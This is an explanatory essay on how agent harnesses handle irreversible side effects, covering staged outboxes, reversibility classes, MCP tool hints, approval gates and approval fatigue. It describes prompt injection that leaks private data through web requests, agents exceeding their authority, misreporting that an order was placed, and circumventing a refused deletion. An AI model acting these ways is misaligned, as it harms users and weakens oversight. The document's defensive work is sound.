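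Sun and colleagues built an agent on these principles and tested it on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. The agent checks each piece of work before building on it and retries any piece that fails. It scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, but took more than twice as many coding steps. When the researchers let failed attempts stay in the agent's files and memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%, so keeping failed work separate evidently helps an agent get the right answer. The tasks involved no payments or messages, so the scores don't measure how well the design protects people outside the system.

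### When the plan needs a real reply

The cancellation emails are easy to stage because no later step depends on the replies. Refunds are harder. If each email has to quote the refund's reference number, the harness can leave a blank and fill it in at release. But if some refunds fail because 12 cards are closed, and the agent should offer those buyers a bank transfer, it can't plan those offers until the harness has actually tried the refunds.

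The harness then has to split the plan. It checks and releases the refunds, lets the agent read the replies, and stages the emails for a second check. The first check can't catch a mistake that only the emails would reveal.

Trofimov and Novikov name two services that reduce the need for such splits. A quote gives the price without placing an order, and a hold reserves something until a set time. Either would have kept the travel agent within its budget, but neither helps in a negotiation, where the agent learns the other side's answer only by making an offer. An agent also can't easily tell which tools offer quotes or holds, because MCP's standard labels have no field for them.

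The "queued" reply also creates a risk. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that an agent may note "order placed" before it knows the outcome, and keep acting on the note after the commit has failed. If the promoter asks whether the buyers have their money, the answer should come from the outbox. The harness also needs to report to the model what happened to each entry after the release.

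### Effects that go out of date while they wait

He and Yu describe a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending rules and a manager's approval before it places an order. Any of the four can change while the agent is planning. A change to the certificate's status is the hardest to detect, because the issuer can withdraw the certificate without altering the file, so the file will still match the saved copy.

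If the concert plan waits an hour to be checked, the box office may refund five of the buyers by hand during that hour. Releasing the outbox would then refund them twice. The harness has to compare each order with its current record just before it sends the refund, but a clerk could still refund a buyer between the comparison and the payment.

*AstronOS* (2026) closes this gap for its own records by checking the version as part of the commit, much as the conditional update for undoing step 2 does. This check doesn't cover the outside effects of tools. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a single-use reservation for one exact effect, which lapses if the policy or any relevant record changes before the effect goes out. He and Yu go further and protect everything the decision relied on, from the time of the check until the result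 is safely stored. Their prototype blocked every fault in a suite of 28 test sequences and added about three milliseconds per commit.

The promoter can lock her own order records for the second or so that a refund takes, but she can keep an airline's fare fixed only if the airline offers a hold.

Waiting can also do harm when the plan is right. If an email telling people not to come to Friday's concert is held until Saturday morning, it will reach them after they have already stood outside a locked hall.

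### A release that stops halfway

Even after a plan has passed its check, the system still has to send the 200 refunds and 200 emails one after another. If the payment company's service goes down after 130 refunds, some of the effects will have happened and the rest will still be in the outbox.

Databases that share a transaction use two rounds to ensure that either all of them commit or none do. Each database first guarantees that it can commit, and they commit only after all have given that guarantee. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't support the first round. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no program running on top of such tools can guarantee that several irreversible effects all happen or all fail. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects happened and which failed.

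The programmer can still choose an order that makes a partial release less harmful. If the harness sends all the refunds first, a failure after 130 refunds leaves 130 buyers with a refund but no explanation, and the other 70 with neither. If it sends each buyer both the refund and the explanation before moving to the next, a failure after 130 buyers leaves only the other 70 waiting.

```
function release(outbox):
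    save the list of orders that passed the check
    mark these orders "cancellation pending"
    for each order in the list:
        if stop_flag: end the release
        if someone else has changed the order since the check:
            put it on a list for a person and go to the next order
        for each effect in (refund, email):
            mark the effect "sending" and save
            result = run_tool(effect, its key)
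            if result is not a success:
                put the order on a list for a person
                end the release
            mark the effect "sent" and save
        mark the order "cancelled"
    if every order is cancelled: delete the event's files
```

The whole plan must pass its check before the harness releases it, one buyer at a time. Each order stays pending until its buyer has received both the money and the email. The harness deletes the files last because someone fixing a failed release may need the contracts.

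The saved list also helps after a crash. Cordon writes a similar list, called a commit manifest, before it releases anything. After a restart, pending entries stay pending. If Cordon had already started sending an entry, it resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the concert harness crashed while emailing buyer 131, the promoter would need to check whether that email was sent and would still have 69 buyers to deal with.

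## Which side effects cannot be undone

A harness can hold back or reverse the right effects only if its tools are labelled correctly. Mislabelling the email tool made Atomix send messages that it should have dropped. To label each tool, the promoter's programmer has to work out what can be undone if a call turns out to be wrong.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi, who ran the tests of undo commands for files, Git and SQLite, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

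- Somebody has recorded the whole earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting may write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

All three conditions have to hold. For example, the payment company's list of refunds is a complete record, but it doesn't entitle the promoter to take the money back.

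| Action | Is the earlier state on record? | Can the promoter restore it alone? | Is the change still unseen and unused outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an order cancelled | Yes, if the harness saved the status | Yes | Until the buyer checks the ticket |
| Email a buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Refund $50 to a card | Yes | No, the buyer has to pay again. | No |
| Delete a folder that the storage service keeps for 30 days | Yes, for 30 days | Yes, if the service lets her | Usually |
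| Give an outsider access to the buyer list | Yes | Yes, she can withdraw the access. | Until the outsider opens the list |
| Unlock the concert hall overnight | Yes | Yes, she can lock it again. | Until somebody walks in |

Changes to access can do lasting harm, even though the permission itself is easy to reset. If an agent gives an outsider access to a list of ticket buyers and the outsider copies it, withdrawing the permission won't restore the buyers' privacy. Taking access away can also do lasting harm. For example, if the agent locks the box office manager out on the evening of a big sale, customers who gave up won't come back when she restores the account.

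A retention period helps only if the right person can use it to restore what was deleted. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the record existed, but the customer couldn't restore it without Railway's help.

### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi build these conditions into a scale of five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed. | Reading the 200 orders |
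| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, when all three conditions hold | Editing a private poster file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost and an acceptable result | Booking a hall that charges $100 for cancelling |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Closing the box office manager's account |
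| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect. | Emailing the buyers |

Under one proposal, an agent may carry out R0 and R1 actions by itself, reporting the R1 ones afterwards. For R2 actions it should ask or stay within an approved budget, and for R3 actions it should ask every time. It should never carry out an R4 action without a person's authorization.

A refund arguably belongs in R3, because getting the money back depends on each buyer.

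An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one, but Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for notifications sent as a by-product. If the payment company automatically sends a receipt with each refund, they ignore the receipt and class the refund by whether the money can come back. Someone who counted the receipt as a message to an outsider would choose R4. Waghmare and Sufi concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

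### The same call in different settings

Whether a tool call can be undone depends on more than the tool's name and arguments. Suppose the agent calls `delete_folder` on the event's folder. If the folder holds the only copies of the supplier contracts, the call is R4. If the harness has just saved a copy where the agent can't reach it, the same call is R1. If the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the promoter can recover the contracts only within that time.

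Waghmare and Sufi let a programmer lower the class of such a call by declaring what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. If the harness can't confirm before a call that it has made the copy, the call goes back to its original class. The copy lowers the class only for the state it contains, so saving a file doesn't make a payment or a message restorable.

Whether a tool's side effects can be undone depends on its arguments as much as on backups. The same database tool may accept one command that reads a single order and another that deletes every order. The scheme classes each tool by its worst use, and rules can then lower the class for particular arguments. Such a rule has to recognise a form of command known to be safe. Checking that the command contains no dangerous words isn't enough. Even checking that it starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data,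 isn't enough, because a SELECT command can call a function that changes the database.

The effect can also depend on software that the programmer doesn't control, such as the browser whose tab the agent closes.

### Harmless calls that add up to a disclosure

Reading the buyer list changes nothing outside the conversation, and opening a web page normally doesn't either, but an agent that does both can reveal the list to a stranger. The request for a page includes its web address, and the agent can put data in that address. If it reads the buyers' names and then opens a page whose address contains them, whoever runs the site receives the names, and this cannot be undone.

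An attacker can cause this by leaving instructions where the agent will read them, such as the comment field of a ticket order. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains MCP, describes such an attack, which researchers demonstrated with a calendar event. The model read malicious instructions in the event's description through a calendar tool, then carried them out with a tool for running code on the user's machine. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. People often use tools from several makers in one session, so no maker can tell whether its tool will complete this combination.

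Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore also tracks what the agent has done earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, the system rates every later call that could send data out as R4, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. In a replay of recorded runs, this rule flagged attacks that a simple split between reading and writing missed. The concert agent reads the orders at step 1, so every later web request would be R4 unless the programmer had approved the site.

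### A ratio for the whole task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, started from a different problem, a user who changes her mind while the agent is working. They use four classes:

- Idempotent actions, in a narrower sense than usual, leave the outside world as it was, like reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can leave an acceptable state.
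- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

Their main claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If the agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, offsetting it leaves somebody with a loss. If the conflicting action is irreversible, nothing can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from the definitions. In practice, a smarter model can't reduce these losses after the fact, but better tools or a better order of steps can. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) likewise warns that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, which is another reason to delete the concert files last.

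Zhai and colleagues summarise a task in one number:

*reversibility ratio = number of idempotent and reversible tools ÷ number of tools available for the task*

The concert agent has five tools. Reading orders is idempotent, and marking them cancelled is reversible if their previous status was saved. Issuing refunds and sending emails are compensable on this scale, and deleting the files without a backup is irreversible. Two of the five tools are idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the delete tool moved files to a holding area instead, the ratio would rise to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

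The ratio is easy to work out before a run, but it can mislead because it counts tools and ignores how often the agent uses them. The full concert run makes 403 calls, and only two of them are idempotent or reversible. Adding five read-only tools would raise the original ratio from 0.4 to 0.7 without preventing any mistaken refunds. Zhai and colleagues also state that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. This claim needs an extra assumption about how often the agent picks each tool. With a ratio of 0.4, the formula predicts at least 60 such actions in a run of 99 separate order lookups and one email, but only the email has an unavoidable cost.

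They tested their method on simulated jobs such as planning an event. Just after the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, the user asked for something that contradicted it. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or offsets the work from that point and keeps everything before it. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting over (3.17), but threw away less than one completed step per run, compared with 11 when starting over.

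The test gives weaker support to the ratio itself. The method's quality score was 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible, 3.06 at a ratio of 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came when the first few compensable tools were introduced, and lowering the ratio further made little difference. The score of an agent that knew the revised request from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so part of the decline was unrelated to undoing work.

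### POLAR's graded score

Kang and colleagues base POLAR's scores, which must reach 0.80 for a change to go ahead, on five tiers. A person sorts each tool into one of them in advance:

- Another tool exactly reverses it.
- It can reverse its own effect while some condition holds.
- Another tool compensates for it, with a loss such as a cancellation fee.
- It uses up something that nobody can replace.
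- It has an effect outside the system, such as an email.

Tools in the last two tiers score 0. For the others, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change and scores that sequence.

The scale is coarse. Among 979 sequences that POLAR accepted, only four scores occurred: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 would have blocked the 105 sequences that scored 0.81. Raising the threshold slightly may therefore block a whole group of sequences.

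Across six models and the three customer service domains of τ²-bench, POLAR raised the average score in 8 of 18 cases. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, while the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with grading changes by how well they can be undone. Kang and colleagues repeated the airline test with one model and let POLAR use only exact inverses. None of the airline's tools has an exact inverse, so POLAR refused almost every change. The model gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 when POLAR used the exact, conditional and compensable tiers together. Refusing nearly every change worked about as well as judging each one, perhaps because a weak model's changes were so often wrong.

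### Where the three schemes disagree

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the orders | R0 | Idempotent | Not scored |
| Book a hall that charges for cancelling | R2 | Compensable | Between 0 and 1, depending on the fee |
| Send an email | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Delete the only copy of a file | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

The two schemes label email differently because they serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the user can still get an acceptable result, which a correction may achieve. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take the information back, which is impossible. The stricter label is safer for deciding what an agent may do without asking, since a correction may come too late.

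### MCP's own hints

Many tools come with a rough label already. In MCP, a tool's maker can attach four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | What it tells the harness | Value if the maker leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing. | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it. | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe. | No |
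| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems. | Yes |

None of the hints covers a backup, a refund or a deadline for undoing something. They also depend on the tool maker's honesty and care, since a maker can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore says that programs should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from a server they don't trust. The protocol's post adds that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. Many makers leave the hints out, and harnesses differ in how strictly they then assume that a tool could do harm.

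### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a scale from R0 (changes nothing) to R4 (irreversible). They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools in their registry that change anything make irreversible changes. These figures don't measure how often agents' changes are irreversible, because each tool counts once, however rarely agents use it, and the labels are drafts.

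They compared 481 of these labels with classes derived from the makers' hints. Tools with a read-only hint became R0, other open-world tools became R4, and the remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The label and the hint-based class differed for 118 tools. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these, which leads to extra caution. The 33 with a lower class are more worrying. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint. All 13 R2 tools in the comparison also differed, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

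A review of the registry found more disagreement. Sufi rated 148 tools, and the ratings matched the registry's for 75, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The ratings mostly agree at the ends of the scale and rarely in the middle. The R1 row matters most because R1 is the highest class in which the scheme lets an agent make a change without asking. The review moved 30 of the 31 tools in that row to a class that requires a person's approval or an approved budget. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which tool descriptions often don't specify.

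These figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the right answers. The comparison with the hints is between two unverified sets of labels. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author of the study and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one proposal was plainly wrong, since it treated a browser search tool as read-only although the tool could write its results to a file.

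The match is about 51% partly because the sample includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, which overrepresents these rare classes. Weighting each row by how common its class is would raise the match to about 74%, though that figure would still measure agreement rather than accuracy. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks tested whether the code applied the rules correctly, not whether the labels were right.

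### Irreversible and serious

A reversibility label doesn't show how much a mistake matters. If the agent deletes the only draft of a poster that the promoter has already rejected, the loss is irreversible but trivial. If it pays a $200,000 deposit to the wrong hall, and the hall returns the money after 90 days for a $500 fee, the payment is compensable. But the promoter may be unable to pay her staff in the meantime, and her company could fail.

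Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace judging how severe a side effect is. The harness also needs limits on amounts and on the number of people affected, like the promoter's rule allowing ten refunds before review.

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to penalise side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simulated agents with a penalty subtracted from the reward for the task:

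*total reward = task reward − β × loss of options*

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase rather than break it, but will still break eggs to make an omelette because the omelette's reward outweighs the penalty.

One way to measure the loss is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the state it is compared with. Any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

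*loss = average, over all states, of max(reachability if the agent had done nothing − reachability now, 0)*

Suppose a room has two vases that nobody can repair. Each is whole or broken, which makes four possible states. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the loss, the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If it breaks both at once, it can reach only one, and the loss is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

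The agent's behaviour also depends on which state the penalty uses for comparison. In one simulation, penalising any departure from the starting state led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it, since eating is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step.

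Relative reachability distinguishes large losses of options from small ones, but it gives every state equal weight, so losing an option that nobody wants counts as much as losing one that a company depends on. It also needs a list of possible states, which is available for a small simulated room but not for a ticket business.

### The default for unknown tools

A new tool may have no label and no trustworthy hints. Waghmare and Sufi put such a tool in R4 until someone classifies it, and MCP's defaults are similarly pessimistic. If the promoter connects a new texting service, the R4 default will hold the first text. RAC's default assumes no side effects, so it would let all 200 go out.

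Assuming the worst about unlabelled tools also has a drawback. If a user connects a seating-plan service with 20 unlabelled tools that only read data, the harness will stop the agent at every lookup to ask for approval. People who keep approving harmless lookups may well stop reading the requests.

POLAR similarly blocks a call when it can't find an acceptable way to undo the change. This was the reason for 910 of the 1,745 calls it blocked. Another 833 had an effect outside the system, and in the shop these were mainly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for. Nobody checked which blocked calls would have done harm, so the number blocked by mistake is unknown.

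Blocked calls tend to involve the same few tools. One airline tool, which changes the flights in a reservation, accounts for at least 260 of the 910 calls without an acceptable undo. A programmer can therefore avoid much of the unnecessary blocking by reviewing the most frequently blocked tools first and leaving the rest in R4. Better labels won't unblock returns and exchanges, because those calls do affect somebody outside the system, so the harness has to let a person approve them.

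## Asking for consent before an irreversible step

An approval gate holds an action in the harness until a person allows or refuses it. For an email, it is often the last protection before the commit point. The gate has to be part of the harness's code, because an instruction in the conversation can get lost, as Summer Yue's did.

### How a gate works

Suppose the agent asks to delete Friday's event folder, and the storage service keeps no deleted files.

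1. **Hold the exact call.** The harness saves the tool's name, its arguments, and the names and versions of the 30 files.
2. **Show the effect.** The promoter sees which files will go and that nobody can recover them.
3. **Record the decision.** The harness saves her answer, her name, the time and what the screen showed her.
4. **Recheck.** It confirms that nobody has pressed stop and that the folder still holds the same files.
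5. **Run that call and no other.** It runs the saved call once, and the approval is then used up.

```
function run_with_approval(call):
    request = {new identifier, exact copy of call,
               versions of the records it affects, expiry time}
    save request
    show its effect and what nobody can recover
    answer = wait for a person until the expiry time
    save answer, with the person's name and the time
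    if answer is not "allow":          return "not run", with the reason
    take the lock that the stop button also uses
        if stop_flag or any record has changed:
            return "not run: ask again"
        mark request "used" and save   # before the call, in case of a crash
        start the saved copy of call
    release the lock
```

If the box office adds a signed contract while the promoter is deciding, the recheck finds 31 files instead of 30, and the harness asks for her consent again. Once she approves, the harness runs its saved copy of the call rather than asking the model to repeat it, because the model might name the parent folder instead. The gate pauses only its own call, so emails on a parallel branch need a gate too.

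A refusal can also mean different things. If the promoter refuses to let the agent delete the folder, the agent may try deleting the 30 files one by one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The promoter's screen could offer "not this call" and "keep these files", and the harness would enforce her choice.

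### What the person needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command without its effect. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with a saved snapshot and no network, then reports the effects to a separate language model. If that model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

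Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The approver was a model, so the test doesn't show how much a report of effects would help a person. A sandbox can't preview a refund, because the payment company is outside it.

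For refunds, the harness can compile the facts from the order records: "Refund $50 to each of 200 buyers, $10,000 in total. These orders are for Saturday. You cancelled Friday. You can't take the money back without each buyer's agreement." The promoter is far more likely to catch the mistake with this prompt than with "Run refund_card 200 times?"

The agent's own explanation should come after these facts, if it appears at all. Joshi puts the harness's reason for asking first in an approval request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that never receives the agent's prose, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A persuasive explanation can mislead people too.

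### One action, a batch or the whole plan

| What the promoter approves | Questions in the concert run | What she can check | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | 402 | One refund or email at a time | Almost anything, once she stops reading |
| Each batch | 4 | The exact list of orders or files | One wrong entry among 200 |
| The plan, before it starts | 1 | The agent's description of what it will do | Anything the agent later does differently |

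People seem to read plans more critically than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of its coding agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference must arise because there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a request to list a folder.

Approving a plan written in prose doesn't settle which calls the agent will make. "Refund the buyers" could mean the buyers on Friday's list or Saturday's. With staging, one approval can cover the exact contents of the outbox. If the plan can't be staged, asking partway through is next best. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

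### Why irreversible steps should come late

In the concert run, the agent can read the orders, mark them "cancellation pending" and draft the emails before it does anything irreversible, so a refusal at that point does the promoter little harm.

Each of these earlier steps is also a chance to discover a mistake. Suppose the agent has an 8% chance of picking the wrong concert, and three later checks each reveal half of the remaining mistakes. Emails sent at the start would be wrong 8% of the time. Sending them after the three checks lowers this to 8% × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1% with the same model.

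Friday's buyers need the emails before they leave home, so "as late as the plan allows" means early enough for the promoter to read the list before that deadline.

### When to ask

A simple rule weighs the likely loss against the trouble of asking:

*ask if chance of error × unrecoverable loss > cost of asking*

The unrecoverable loss is the loss that remains after every available undo and compensation. Asking for consent takes the person's time, and the delay can cause harm.

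Suppose the chance of error is 1% and the promoter's time is worth $60 an hour. She expects a quarter of wrongly refunded buyers to keep the money, so a mistaken $50 refund loses her $12.50 on average. She estimates that each mistaken cancellation email does $20 of damage through empty seats and lost goodwill. She needs 30 seconds to check one refund and five minutes to check a list of 200 emails.

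| Action | Chance of error × loss | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | 1% × $12.50 = about $0.13 | $0.50 | No |
| 200 emails | 1% × $4,000 = $40 | $5 | Yes |

If the harness applied the rule to each refund separately, it would never ask for consent. But if the agent has picked the wrong concert, all 200 refunds are wrong, and the unrecoverable loss is $2,500. At a 1% chance of error, that is an expected loss of $25, well above the $5 cost of checking one list. The harness should therefore apply the rule to the whole group of calls that a single mistake would make wrong.

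The rule also relies on averages, so it can understate the need to check when a single error would be ruinous. A promoter who would go bankrupt if a $200,000 deposit went astray should check that payment however unlikely an error is.

### Why the chance of error is hard to know

For the emails, the two sides of the rule are equal when the chance of error is $5 ÷ $4,000 = 0.125%, or one in 800. The promoter only has to judge whether the true chance is higher than that, without estimating it exactly.

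An agent's error rate is hard to establish from experience. If an agent has made no mistake in *n* similar runs, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The user would need 2,400 faultless cancellations to conclude that the rate is below 0.125%, and she may cancel only two concerts a year. The runs also have to be alike, so a hundred good runs in months with one concert are weak evidence about a month with two.

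Published error rates come from other tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority a user gives them. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

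They ran every task with four recent models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The harness alone could change the rate. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and in 18.9% in the third. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

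The researchers chose situations in which agents were known to misbehave and left the forbidden action available, so the one-in-five rate does not apply to everyday use. They also counted only violations they had defined in advance, so the agents may have committed others.

The study also bears on whether agents can decide for themselves when to ask. The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but it is only an association, and the user was a simulation that always refused forbidden actions. Agents that consulted this user sometimes overstepped anyway, and the test had no gate to hold an action until the user agreed to it.

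### Which calls to gate

*SABER* (2025) gives a reason to focus on calls that change something. It compared runs of three models on the customer service benchmark τ-bench with correct reference runs. Each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. A 92% cut, for example, would lower an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to about 24% (odds of 0.32 to 1). Extra or missing lookups mattered much less. State-changing steps made up only 14–18% of all steps.

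This result is partly due to the benchmark, which scores a run largely by whether the database ends up in the correct state. The measure also counts actions without comparing their targets. An agent that refunds all of Saturday's buyers makes as many refunds as one that refunds Friday's buyers, so its deviation would be zero.

The SABER system asks the user to confirm each step that changes state, which happens in about one turn in six. It also reminds the model of its rules and trims old conversation. Together, these measures raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3-Thinking, by a relative 28% on airline tasks. However, the users who gave the confirmations were simulated.

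Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different consent rules would interrupt a person by replaying recorded agent runs and counting the calls at which each rule would have required consent. Their own rule requires consent before every change that can't be exactly reversed, including possible leaks of data the agent has read.

| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held, of 29 |
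|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every call that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's rule | 1,904 | 29 |

Their rule held 11 more attack actions than the plain read/write rule, but it required nine more questions. All 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reads, the number of attack actions held fell back to 18. The 29 actions also don't cover every successful attack. By the benchmark's measure, attacks succeeded in 47 runs, but in 18 of those runs the researchers couldn't link the success to a particular action.

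Either rule imposes a considerable burden of about 1.6 questions per harmless run, with a question on more than one call in five. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a question.

All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person approved or refused any step. The replay also kept counting after each pause, although a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run. The figures therefore show where a gate would pause for consent, but not whether a person would have made the right decision.

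### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

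These testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, so people may do better with their own files or money. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts. However, independent studies point the same way:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others.
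- In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.
- Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

Another explanation, from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that the user has to pursue a goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is correct and safe.

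Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* says this share passed 40% among the most experienced users, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. These users may have switched from approving each action to watching the run. Watching can work for a slow series of file edits, but not for a deletion that takes one call.

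The ask-or-act rule assumed that the promoter always catches the mistake. If she doesn't, the benefit of asking shrinks:

*benefit of asking = chance of error × unrecoverable loss × chance that the person catches it*

For the 200 emails, a 13.6% chance of catching the mistake gives a benefit of $5.44, barely more than the $5 cost of asking. At 5%, the benefit is $2, less than the cost. The agent should ask her fewer questions overall, so that she reads this one, rather than send the emails unchecked. It also needs a limit that doesn't depend on her attention, such as the cap of ten emails before review.

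Asking for consent more often can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous calls over a long session. A broad gate stops all ten for review, but it asks so often that the person catches only 5% of them, or 0.5 on average. A narrow gate stops only six, but it asks rarely enough that the person catches 17% of those, or about one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test real people.

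Truly irreversible actions may be rare enough that asking for consent only before those would work. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, which summarises the February study, puts them at 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. That would mean eight consent requests per 1,000 actions. The replay's rate was far higher because its tasks involved many bookings and orders, and because the rule also required consent for changes that someone could offset or repair with effort.

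### The case for automatic checks, and the reply

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model, which doesn't get tired, to check the riskier tool calls and block those it classifies as dangerous or outside the user's wishes. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

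Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By version 2.1.283 it was the starting mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

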